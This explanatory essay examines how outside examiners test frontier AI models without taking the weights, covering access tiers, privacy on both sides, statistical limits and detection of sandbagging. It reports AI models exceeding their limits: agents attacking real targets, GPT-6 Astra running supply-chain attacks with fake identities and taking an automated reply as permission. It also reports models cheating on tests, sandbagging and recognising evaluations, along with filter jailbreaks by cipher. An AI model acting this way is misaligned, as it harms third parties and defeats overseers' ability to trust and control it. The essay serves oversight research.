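# Secure evaluation setups that let outside examiners test AI models without taking the weights

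## What an outside test must show, and why the weights stay with the host

Developers of large AI models test them before release, and increasingly let outsiders test them too. These include METR, which measures how much substantial work a model can do by itself, and Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly pursue aims of their own. Governments have also set up testing bodies. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Most of these tests check for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or automated cyberattacks, or for ways around a model's safety measures.

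The host holds the model and sets the conditions of the test. It is usually the developer, but sometimes the state where the model is located. The examiner is the outside person or body that does the testing, and a foreign examiner answers to another state. The host most wants to keep the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. The weights are stored in files, and anyone who copies those files can run the model on suitable hardware without the developer's help or permission. An examiner can do a good deal without the weights, by sending prompts to the model on the host's machines and getting the answers back through an interface, usually an API (a channel by which one program sends requests to another).

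Some tests require examiners to fine-tune the model or observe its internals as well as read its answers. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on chosen examples, which changes its weights. An examiner may use it to find out whether a model that declines a dangerous request would comply after a little retraining. The internals are what one can observe inside a model while it runs. These are activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes between input and output, and gradients, which measure how the result would change if one of those numbers changed slightly. Researchers call access black-box if it covers only outputs, grey-box if it adds some internals or training functions, and white-box if it covers everything, including the weights.

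### Why a copy is irreversible, and why a state might still invite a foreigner

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) distinguishes between a trained model as information, which people can inspect, copy and share, and as a tool, which people can use. Most later proposals rest on this distinction. A developer can let others use the tool in certain ways while keeping the information, which Shevlane calls structured access. His early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users reached through a web page or an API.

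Information can't be taken back once it is shared, and whoever receives it can pass it on. In the standard example, Meta sent LLaMA, a language model then under development, to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Meta could have closed the researchers' accounts if they had worked through an interface, but it couldn't withdraw files already in circulation.

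Someone who steals the weights can also remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training.

With a domestic examiner, the host can fall back on the law. Casper and colleagues point to financial auditing, where confidentiality clauses, terms of engagement and, in the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act hold auditors to account for what they learn. These safeguards depend on a court or regulator with power over the auditor. The host's courts may have very little power over the staff of a foreign government's institute, and in that case the host has to rely on technical and physical barriers for the protection that contracts provide at home.

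A state might nonetheless invite such an examiner as a confidence-building measure. Diplomats popularised these measures during the Cold War to "address, prevent, or resolve uncertainties among states". *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop held by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California, lists crisis hotlines and incident sharing among the candidates for AI. An invited test would serve a similar purpose. The host accepts some exposure, without any treaty obligation, to show a worried rival that a model is less dangerous or better guarded than the rival fears. The test should reassure the rival only to the extent that the examiner could have found something bad. A visit in which a foreign expert types a few dozen prompts under supervision carries almost no risk for the host and ought to change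 few minds.

Foreign experts already inspect sensitive sites. In support of on-site testing, Casper and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. The analogy is limited because an examiner could copy a model's weights and take them off site, which is not possible with a reactor.

### Secrets on both sides

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that outside testing is unreliable unless the examiner's secrets are kept safe as well as the host's, and that current arrangements protect the host's far better.

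In their definition, I_M is the set of information the model's owner knows, and I_E is the set the evaluator knows. The owner wants to keep a subset of I_M, called P_M, from the evaluator, and the evaluator wants to keep a subset of I_E, called P_E, from the owner. The evaluator needs R_E, a subset of I_M, to run the test, and the owner needs R_M, a subset of I_E, to permit it. A privacy problem exists when one party needs something the other wants to keep private, for instance when P_M ∩ R_E is non-empty. The problem is mutual when P_M ∩ R_E and P_E ∩ R_M are both non-empty. "Information" here includes know-how, access to files, and assurances about what the other side is doing.

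Hosts keep their models' weights, architecture and training methods private. When Bucknall and colleagues wrote, the most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress halves the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a leaked technique would be worth a lot of money to a competitor. Hosts also guard their training data, which may contain personal or copyrighted material, and the details of their safeguards, which would help an attacker.

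An examiner can use nearly all of this. Without the training data, for example, an examiner may mistake recall for reasoning. GPT-4 once impressed researchers by drawing a unicorn in a graphics language for typeset documents. The drawing is less impressive if the training data contained many like it, and people had posted collections of animals drawn in that language online.

Examiners mainly need to keep their test questions secret. If the questions end up in the next model's training data, later scores measure memorization. Questions about cyberattacks or weapons can also be dangerous in themselves, and a government's questions may reveal what its experts know. Examiners should hide the scoring method too, since a developer who knows it can raise the score without improving what it is meant to measure.

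Hosts want assurance that the examiner stays within the agreed bounds and handles sensitive material properly. The obvious way to get it is to watch what the examiner types, which includes the questions, though hosts may have no particular wish to read them. When the test runs through the host's own API, every question reaches the host's servers anyway. Some developers promise certain customers that they will retain no data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an examiner could verify this. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, responded by keeping a "semi-private" set for commercial models, and they tested OpenAI's o3 on that set rather than the fully private one.

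One objection is that examiners do a worse job when they keep their methods secret from the host. After METR, then called ARC, audited an Anthropic model, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the audit find more if it had known more about the method. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the host can instead give the examiner more access and information, and that independence is worth having to rediscover some of what the host already knew. That seems right for an examiner with good engineers and plenty of time, but it is much less convincing for one with a few days.

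The other objection is that nobody can check the quality of a secret test. The proposed answer is to have an accreditation body vouch for examiners and to publish more about tests in less sensitive fields. This would not solve the problem between rival states, because both would need to trust the accreditation body.

The host has the bargaining power because testing is mostly voluntary and it can decline a test if it dislikes the terms. Bucknall and colleagues consider three possible solutions: a trusted intermediary, cryptographic guarantees and special hardware. The hardware approach has been tried in small pilots of double-blind evaluation, in which the examiner cannot see the weights and the host cannot see the questions.

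### Five claims an examiner may want to support

How much access an examiner needs depends on the claim they want to make after the test. There are at least five possible claims: the model can do X, it cannot do X, its safeguards hold, the tested model is the one in use, and the developer's practices are as described. A setup that gives ample access for one of these may be useless for another.

An examiner needs only one success to show that a model can do something. If the model writes a working attack on a piece of software under conditions that rule out a memorised answer, this shows it can write that attack, even if the examiner had poor access to the model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes evaluations as establishing lower bounds on capability.

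It is harder to show that a model cannot do something. Suppose an examiner tries a task 300 times and the model fails every time. If the attempts are independent and each would succeed with probability p, the chance of no successes is (1 − p)^300, which drops below 5 per cent once p exceeds about 1 per cent. The examiner can therefore say with fair confidence that this prompt, with these tools, works less than one time in a hundred. The result does not show how the model would do with a cleverer prompt, better tools, a longer run or fine-tuning. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance, and a finding of inability is only as good as the elicitation behind it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) listed as a limitation that models sometimes have capabilities unknown to the research community.

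Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on a model's capabilities within the current paradigm. This is hard to dispute if establishing a bound means proving it. Casper and colleagues likewise observe that a finite number of queries guarantees nothing about a black-box system without further assumptions. But people usually have to make decisions without proof, and some tests provide better evidence than others. If a skilled team that can fine-tune the model fails for a month to elicit a capability, that is far better evidence that the model lacks it than an afternoon of failed attempts through a chat window. An examiner's report is hard to interpret unless the examiner discloses which kind of test took place.

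A model may also perform below its real ability, which is called sandbagging. It can do this on its own or because it was trained to. Sandbagging is easier for a model with evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, showed low rates of deception in Apollo Research's tests, but Apollo raised the concern that this might have been because the model recognised the test rather than because it was well behaved. A foreign examiner also has to consider that the host may have trained the model to do badly.

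A claim that safeguards hold is tested like a claim that a model lacks an ability, except that the examiner tries to break the safeguards instead of eliciting the ability. One working jailbreak (an input that gets past the safety measures) refutes the claim, while a failed search supports it only in proportion to the skill and time spent searching. An examiner who sees only a refusal cannot tell whether it came from the model's training, a filter on the input or a filter on the output, or whether the model could have answered at all. To find out, the examiner needs to compare the model with a version that has no safeguards.

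Test questions cannot establish model identity, meaning that the tested model is the one in use. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which the cars' software recognised an emissions test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and changed the engine's behaviour. An AI developer would not need such software to detect a test, since it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the system throughout. The tested model may also differ from the one in use for innocent reasons, because developers keep changing models in the weeks before release. If each version had an arbitrary identification number, the host could declare which one the examiner tested without disclosing anything about its design. This would make a false declaration easier to identify later, but would not ensure that the declaration is true.

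A claim about the developer's practices concerns the company more than the model. It may be about who inside the company can reach the weights, what the internal tests found, or how the company responds to a bad result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) covers third-party assessment of such safety and security practices. The evidence consists of documents, code, training records and internal test findings, and Casper and colleagues call access to it "outside-the-box" access. Examiners often receive less. In a 2025 evaluation, OpenAI gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The attestation is useful, but it relies on the host's word.

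### Levels of access

Casper and colleagues started the present argument about access in January 2024. Until then, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading proprietary models had only black-box access, with limited documents at best. Casper and colleagues argued that this was not enough for rigorous work, and that hosts could offer more without giving up the weights. They proposed "de facto white-box access", which lets examiners indirectly run any procedure on the model but not copy its parameters. Two years earlier, Shevlane had sketched a similar arrangement in which an outside researcher uploads a tool for analysing the model, the developer runs it, and only the results go back.

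*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) took a more favourable view of black-box access, treating it as the minimum for an informative audit and as less risky than stronger forms of access. The two positions are closer than they sound, because outputs can show that a model has a capability but are weak evidence that it lacks one. Later experiments on openly available models have mostly favoured deeper access for showing that a capability is absent. The remaining dispute is over how much added risk to the host the better evidence is worth.

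By January 2026 there was no common vocabulary for describing what an examiner had received. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) proposed one in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They separate access to the model, information about the model, and time, and combine these into three access levels. Among their terms, the chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Log-probabilities express how likely the model considers each possible next fragment of text, and an examiner can use them to estimate performance from fewer runs. A loss function is the quantity that training is meant to reduce, so an examiner who can choose it controls what further training aims at.

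| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: prompts and outputs, chain of thought, a version without training to refuse harmful requests, safety filters on or off | Minimal: system prompt (the host's standing instructions to the model), topics excluded from training data, assertions about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Grey-box: adds fine-tuning on the examiner's own data, log-probabilities, control over how the model selects its words, the filters' responses | Substantial: adds the methods behind internal tests and the settings in use at deployment | At least 20 business days |
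| AL3 | White-box: adds full activations and gradients, fine-tuning with a custom loss function, full access to the filters | Comprehensive: adds the make-up of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, rules for staff access | More than 20 business days |

The tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release roughly matched AL1, except that Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week, which is shorter than AL1 requires. For AL2, OpenAI and Anthropic have given the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, several versions of their safety filters, the filters' scores, details of their architecture and a record of known vulnerabilities. AL3 would let an examiner alter a model's activations directly and see whether harmful behaviour appears that no prompt had produced. Researchers have done this with open models, but Charnock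 and colleagues knew of no outside examiner who had piloted white-box access on a closed one.

They tie the levels to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which commits its signatories to giving outside examiners "appropriate" access without defining the term. They read AL1 as matching the code's "best practice", AL2 its "state of the art" and AL3 its "more innovative" methods. They concede that the code is open to interpretation and that they worked from public documents, so actual access may differ from what they describe. They also think the leading companies could provide AL2 today, given existing safeguards.

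The separation into three dimensions seems more useful than the levels themselves. Deep access for three days may be less useful than shallow access for a month, because the examiner has no time to build anything that uses the deeper access. Strength in one dimension also doesn't fully make up for weakness in another. For example, even an examiner who has read the whole training set would find it very hard to detect a backdoor, a trigger that switches on behaviour the model otherwise never shows, by prompting.

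In May 2026 Hurel and colleagues, writing for the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, made shared access tiers the first of their three proposed "pillars". They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, with financial support from Google. They found no international standard for granting outside access. They want developers, examiners and policymakers to agree on one set of terms before jurisdictions define adequate access in incompatible ways, and they offer AL1 to AL3 as a candidate.

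Hurel and colleagues' own paper illustrates the problem. It uses the same three labels but puts the raw chain of thought and the system prompt at AL2, while Charnock and colleagues put both at AL1. It also includes the weights themselves in AL3. Charnock and colleagues list activations, gradients and custom fine-tuning at that level, and note that a host can provide white-box access through an API or on its premises while the parameters stay on its servers. A host that will never part with the weights might therefore grant AL3 access as Charnock and colleagues define it, but will refuse it as Hurel and colleagues define it. The Hurel scheme also covers only evaluation companies and independent researchers, not government regulators, so it does not yet provide for a foreign state's institute.

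## Testing through an interface only

Outside examiners of closed models usually work through the same kind of interface as ordinary customers. How much they can learn depends largely on what the host changes for the test.

### How a test runs

The host gives the examiner a key, a string of characters sent with every request to identify the sender. The host decides which models the key can reach, how many requests the examiner can send per minute and when the key expires. The examiner's software then sends instructions, a question and some settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. On the host's servers, one filter may screen the question before the model answers it, and another may screen the answer. The servers usually log the exchange before returning the answer.

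Many tests now involve a long task, such as breaking into a computer network. The model writes a command, the examiner's machine runs it, and the examiner's software sends back the result with the next request. This can go on for hours. The examiner chooses the task, the tools and the scoring, but the host controls the model and the systems around it.

Rate limits can change a test's result. Charnock and colleagues warn that the limits on a public interface may leave an examiner with too few attempts for a statistically significant finding. Long tasks make this problem worse. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the institute built. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens, the fragments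 of text that a model reads and writes. Earlier that year, AISI reported that raising the cap on an agent's computing power changes its measured capability. A host that sets a low cap may therefore make its model look weaker, even unintentionally.

The host also decides which version of the model answers, since the examiner's request identifies the model only by name. OpenAI replied to the Zero Energy results that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

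### What special arrangements add

An examiner using the public interface faces the same safeguards as any customer, and these can hide the model's capabilities. The host can switch off the filters, so that any remaining refusals come from the model itself. It can also supply a "helpful-only" variant, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

The right configuration depends on the claim being tested. An examiner who wants to know whether a model could help build a weapon should use the helpful-only variant, because refusals can hide what the model is able to do. To find out whether the ordinary model tends to break rules, the examiner needs that model with its filters off, since the helpful-only variant lacks training that may restrain it. To test the safeguards, the examiner needs all of them on.

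Some hosts also let examiners read the model's chain of thought, which can help them tell whether a model tried and failed or underperformed on purpose. OpenAI says it gave several outside organisations this access, and that it helped them identify sandbagging and scheming they might otherwise have missed. It also gave testers early checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved before training is complete. These give examiners more time before release and may show when an ability disappeared. If an early checkpoint can do a task that a later one refuses or fails, the examiner has a reason to ask what happened in between.

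### What the British and American institutes received in 2025

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic gave this kind of special access to AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CyberScoop reports that OpenAI and AISI worked from May to August on the safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can act on a user's behalf.

OpenAI says it gave the institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, helpful-only model variants and its internal policy guidance on biological misuse. It also disabled some safeguards selectively and let the institute read the chain of thought of its safety monitors, the models that watch conversations for misuse. Reading that reasoning would save an examiner a lot of time, because they could see why the monitor caught an attack and adjust the next attempt, while a tester on the public interface sees only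 that the attack failed.

Whittaker summarises the results of this testing in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in OpenAI's biological safeguards. CAISI found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent and combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The combined attack worked about half the time and could let an attacker impersonate the user. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day. Anthropic let AISI and CAISI attack several iterations of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers got past the filters with requests hidden in ciphers and with universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. Anthropic changed the system's architecture in response.

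AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits the results to the in-depth access the companies gave, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, also reports concrete security improvements (2025). Most of the detail comes from the companies, though, and one working attack is enough to prove each finding, so the findings don't show that the repaired safeguards work.

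### A British test of an American model

AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, shows what an examiner in one country can establish about another country's model. The test followed an accident. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models in July 2026, and that in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet. Most of these 10 runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the rest involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says that AISI had switched off Sol's cyber classifiers, the filters that block cyberattacks, and had given the agents internet access without telling them explicitly how they could use it. When a host removes its safeguards for a test, the examiner has to contain the model.

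The institute then tested whether Astra would do the same thing without real internet access. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) describes the method. A model wrote 100 scenarios in which Astra faces a hard security challenge, earlier attempts have failed, and internet access happens to be on. Most scenarios open with a summary of these attempts, so the examiner doesn't have to run the hours of work leading up to that point. Another model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, simulated the computers and people that Astra dealt with. Souly and colleagues ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns.

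AISI tested GPT-6 Astra through an interface that showed the model's full chain of thought. According to *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the test took place before public release, and the institute disabled the cyber safeguard classifiers to see what the model would attempt without them. The method did not require fine-tuning or access to the model's internals.

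In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that the real target relies on. Astra carried out such an attack on an outside project in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). It created fake identities and used them to deceive developers. Some runs reached the limit while Astra was still trying to open an account, so longer runs might have produced more attacks.

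Souly and colleagues selected ten of the scenarios because Astra had misbehaved most in them during early testing, but this can't explain the gap between Astra and Sol. If the totals weight all 100 scenarios equally, Astra's rate in the other ninety would be about 21 per cent even if it had attacked in every run of those ten, while Sol's could be at most 7 per cent. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is weaker because the institute ran that model on fewer scenarios.

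The chain of thought added a good deal of evidence about why Astra acted as it did. In the ten selected scenarios, Astra asked for permission at least once in 82 per cent of runs, and always received the same automated message telling it to use its best judgement. It treated this message as permission in 44 per cent of runs, in some cases after noting that the message was probably automated. Without the chain of thought, an examiner would have seen only a request, a reply and an attack, and might have concluded that Astra had misunderstood.

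OpenAI judged the same model more favourably. It says that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI's and AISI's results can both be right, because OpenAI's tasks came from everyday work, while AISI put the model in situations where the permitted routes had failed. The difference is a strong argument for outside testing, even through an interface only, because examiners who write their own scenarios may find problems that the host's overall figures obscure.

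The case is less encouraging for rival states, because Britain and the United States are allies and OpenAI chose to provide a model without safeguards before release.

### What 300 failures show

One successful run proves that a model can do a task, and a few more show how reliably it does it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the Zero Energy network in all 12 of its runs, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A model with a true success rate below about 78 per cent would have less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05), so these runs show with 95 per cent confidence that Astra succeeds at least about 78 per cent of the time on this network.

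The examiner still has to check how the model succeeded, because a model that exploits a fault in the test may appear to have an ability it lacks. AISI found in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating tried to cheat. Help Net Security reports that a misconfigured router in Zero Energy gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

Failures are much less informative. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is about 1 per cent, and in general n failures give a bound of roughly 3/n. The examiner would need about 30,000 failed attempts to lower the bound to one in 10,000. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168. At that price, 300 attempts would cost about $50,000 and 30,000 about $5 million.

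Even if testing bounds the success rate at 1 per cent, an attacker may succeed by trying many times. If the true rate is one in 1,000, the examiner has a 74 per cent chance of seeing no success in 300 attempts, while an attacker who automates 10,000 attempts can expect about ten successes.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, and often they aren't. If the examiner writes 60 scenarios and runs each five times, the five runs may fail for the same reason. In the worst case the examiner has only 60 independent observations, and the upper bound rises to about 5 per cent.

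The bound doesn't carry over to other prompts either. When Souly and colleagues added "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to Astra's instructions in the ten selected scenarios, the number of runs with attacks on outside targets fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. A change of version can matter even more. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, and its successor GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the institute disabled the cyber safeguards, so these results also don't describe the models as the public uses them.

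### When the model recognises the test

The calculation also assumes that the model tries as hard in the test as it does elsewhere. A model with evaluation awareness may not. Suppose it recognises nine tests in ten and deliberately fails those. Only about 30 of the 300 attempts then measure its ability, and the upper bound rises from 1 per cent to about 10 per cent. If it recognises every test, the 300 failures set no upper bound, and more attempts of the same kind won't help because the model would recognise those too.

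Disguising a test is difficult. In April 2026 AISI described running OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a closed-off environment (a sandbox) meant to reveal nothing about its surroundings. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

In the Astra test, Souly and colleagues gave the simulating model tools to avoid obvious mistakes and let it go back and correct errors that Astra had noticed. Astra still found some, including a bug in a simulated CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. They call Astra's awareness of the simulation the main potential limitation of their results, and believe it may have led to some of the attacks. A model that suspects it is in a simulation may behave better to look safe,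 or worse because it thinks nothing is real.

An examiner working through an interface has only the model's written output to search for signs that it suspects it is being tested. The chain of thought can help, but the model may not write its suspicions there. When AISI studied cheating, models often cheated without reasoning about it in their chain of thought and didn't reliably admit it when asked. The examiner also can't tell from failed attempts, even three hundred of them, whether the model can't do the task, won't do it or has learned to hide that it can.

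### Who can read the questions

The host's servers have to decrypt every question before the model can read it. In a long task, each request usually also carries the conversation so far, including the commands the model has run and what the examiner's machines returned. The host could reconstruct much of a simulated network from these records. The examiner can keep the scoring rules private unless it also uses the host's models to grade the answers. The Astra test may have exposed its scenarios to a second company as well, if AISI reached Claude Opus 5 through Anthropic's own interface.

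Examiners have relied on contracts and promises not to log to stop the host from keeping their questions. OpenAI says it offered outside testers "zero-data retention where needed". Such a promise has some value, especially if breaking it would lose the company customers or expose it to a lawsuit. But any copying would happen on machines the examiner never sees, and it would not change the model's answers. An examiner could plant a distinctive phrase in the questions and check whether a later model repeats it. A repeat would be good evidence of a leak, but the host may have kept the questions and had its staff read them even if the phrase never appears.

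An examiner who doesn't trust the promise will probably hold back the most sensitive questions. This protects the secrets but weakens the test, because a clean result then doesn't cover the questions that the examiner's government worries about most.

### How much the setup supports

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) lists five ways to draw out a model's abilities: better prompts, better settings, software tools around the model, ways past its safeguards, and fine-tuning. An ordinary interface allows the first four within the host's limits, and fine-tuning only if the host adds it. AISI wrote in the paper that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get close to what a well-motivated actor could achieve. Its results since then are far more striking, but Engadget reports that AISI still describes the Zero Energy scores as minimum capabilities.

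The host gives up little because the weights never leave its servers, although a determined examiner could learn something about the model from large numbers of outputs. Charnock and colleagues also note that a malicious examiner could use a helpful-only model to assist a cyberattack, and that a worrying result could embarrass the company. The host can reduce misuse by logging what the examiner does and closing the account after the test, but an examiner with secret questions will want to avoid logging.

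Testing through an interface gives good evidence that a model can do something dangerous, that it sometimes misbehaves or that its safeguards fail. It gives weak evidence that the model is safe, and almost none if the examiner has only a public account with the usual filters and limits. A foreign examiner offered only an interface should still accept, but should press for the filters to be turned off, visible reasoning and a large computing budget. The Astra result depended on the first two, and the host can provide all three without handing over the weights.

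## What fine-tuning and a view of the internals add

The case for giving examiners more than an interface rests on a short argument:

1. A model may have an ability that it doesn't show in a test, because it is sandbagging or because it isn't in the habit of using the ability on that kind of task.
2. The examiner's prompts may fail to bring the ability out.
3. Fine-tuning the model, or working on its internals, may bring the ability out where prompts fail.
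4. So an examiner who wants to claim that a model lacks an ability needs to fine-tune it or work on its internals.

The conclusion applies only to claims that a model lacks something. Deeper access may still not be enough to support those claims, because a model could hide something even after fine-tuning. Researchers have tested the premises by building models that hide something and asking other people to find it.

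### Prompts against a model that holds back

In 2024 Greenblatt and colleagues introduced password-locked models, which perform well only if the prompt contains a particular string. An experimenter who knows the password can measure the model's full ability and see how much of it a tester recovers without the password. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that fine-tuning reliably recovered the full ability. In a follow-up benchmark in 2025, prompts sometimes recovered it too, but only fine-tuning worked on coding tasks.

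Those experimenters knew that the model was hiding something, but a real examiner doesn't, and has to avoid flagging an honest model as well as missing a dishonest one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested this harder task. A red team of three or four people supplied five models, two of which sandbagged, and a blue team of the same size had to work out which. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations, but could not train the models.

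The blue team correctly classified one of the five models, Oak, which underperformed only on hacking exercises. It missed Cedar, which underperformed on many tasks, and wrote that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed. It also put the chance of sandbagging at over 90 per cent for each of the three honest models, though Taylor and colleagues think the rules of the game encouraged exaggerated numbers. The team relied mainly on transcripts and prompts, so the result is mostly about black-box methods.

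Cedar gained less from prompting than some honest models did, although the team had expected the right prompt to raise a sandbagger's score much more than an honest model's. Even irrelevant prompts sometimes raised an honest model's score. Reading transcripts didn't help identify Cedar as a sandbagger either, because its mistakes looked like those of a weaker model.

The blue team also misjudged Yew, a small model padded to look larger. The team already had the unpadded model as a trusted reference, but it expected better performance from a model of Yew's apparent size and put the chance that Yew was sandbagging at 95 per cent. A foreign examiner who expects a lot from a rival's model and has little trust in the rival could easily make the same mistake.

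Black-box methods did better in an earlier trial game with simpler models, where the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers and accused no honest model. Taylor and colleagues think today's models probably could not reliably sandbag undetected without specific training, though they can't give strong assurances. The second premise is therefore well supported when a host sets out to deceive, but less so when nobody has tampered with the model.

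### What one training example did

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. For each task it tried, the team trained the suspect model repeatedly on a single transcript of a stronger model solving the task, then measured the change in score. Cedar's scores rose above the level that its password unlocked, and the team raised its estimate of the probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25 to 96 per cent.

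The team still got only two out of five right. It cleared one honest model, Maple, but now missed Oak because it had run out of time to train any model on the hacking exercises. When the researchers trained Oak on them after the game, its score rose by about 35 percentage points. This is weaker evidence than the result for Cedar because they already knew Oak was a sandbagger, but the technique was the same.

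The training example has to come from the task being tested. Training on other tasks improved Cedar's scores on most tests but did almost nothing for Oak on the hacking exercises. An examiner worried about one dangerous skill therefore needs a correct demonstration of that skill, which may itself be hazardous and which the examiner's government may want to keep secret. For open-ended work such as research, it may be impossible to produce a reference answer.

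Training the models not to refuse harmful requests didn't raise the sandbaggers' scores either. So the helpful-only variant, which is often the best an examiner can get when testing through an interface, may still sandbag even though it doesn't refuse.

### Teaching a skill or revealing it

A rise in score after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the model had a hidden ability, because the training may have taught it. For example, Oak's password raised its score on the hacking exercises by only 13 points, so the 35-point gain from training overstated how much ability had been hidden.

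Honest models improved too. Most of them reached nearly 100 per cent at noughts and crosses after seeing one game, which taught them winning moves they could repeat because the opponent always played the same way. Baobab, another honest model, gained 10 points on a set of graduate-level science questions. One worked example can't teach much science, so Baobab was probably making better use of what it already knew. This supports the part of the first premise that says a model can underperform out of habit, without hiding anything.

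The blue team used a single example because that limits how much the model can learn. Even so, Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging is easier than detecting it. They recommend that developers train models on the tasks in question and measure the result, whatever causes any improvement.

When fine-tuning raises a model's test score, the skill may have been hidden or newly taught. If attackers can fine-tune the model after release, a skill that takes one example to teach is about as dangerous as a hidden one. If the host will only ever offer the model through an interface without fine-tuning, a score that reflects a taught skill overstates the danger unless someone steals the weights. The difference matters more when the examiner is judging the host's honesty, because a government needs better evidence than a jump in a test score to accuse another of sandbagging.

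Fine-tuning may also miss abilities. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags for reasons of its own. Such a model might perform well on tasks that resemble its training and still underperform elsewhere. It might also deliberately fail during reinforcement learning, leaving few or no successful attempts to reward.

### Reading and editing the internals

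The blue team also used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to tell honest from deceptive activations. The probes correctly gave Cedar high deception scores on many tasks, but the team didn't trust them enough to act on the results. The probes also responded strongly to double negatives, which were a harmless habit of Baobab and Oak. Oak's deception scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when it had its password.

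Le and colleagues edited activations instead of just reading them. They recorded a model's activations when it answered honestly and when it sandbagged, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction, v, of length one. If h is the list of activations at some layer, its coordinate along v is h·v. They replaced that coordinate with t*, the value it has when the model is honest:

h → h − (h·v)v + t*v

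In one small model the coordinate was about −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the edited coordinate passed about +31, roughly 60 per cent of the way between them, and then rose sharply. Setting the coordinate to zero recovered only 26 per cent of the lost performance, while setting it to the honest value recovered nearly all of it. Le and colleagues think this explains why earlier attempts to steer activations failed.

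On eleven password-locked models, the method recovered between 94 and 101 per cent of the gap between sandbagging and honest performance, as much as fine-tuning did. It changed no weights and needed only two to five pairs of examples to find the direction. It was less reliable on code, where it worked on models built for programming but was fragile on a general one. It failed on models altered by circuit-breaking, a different technique that disrupted the activations again after each edit.

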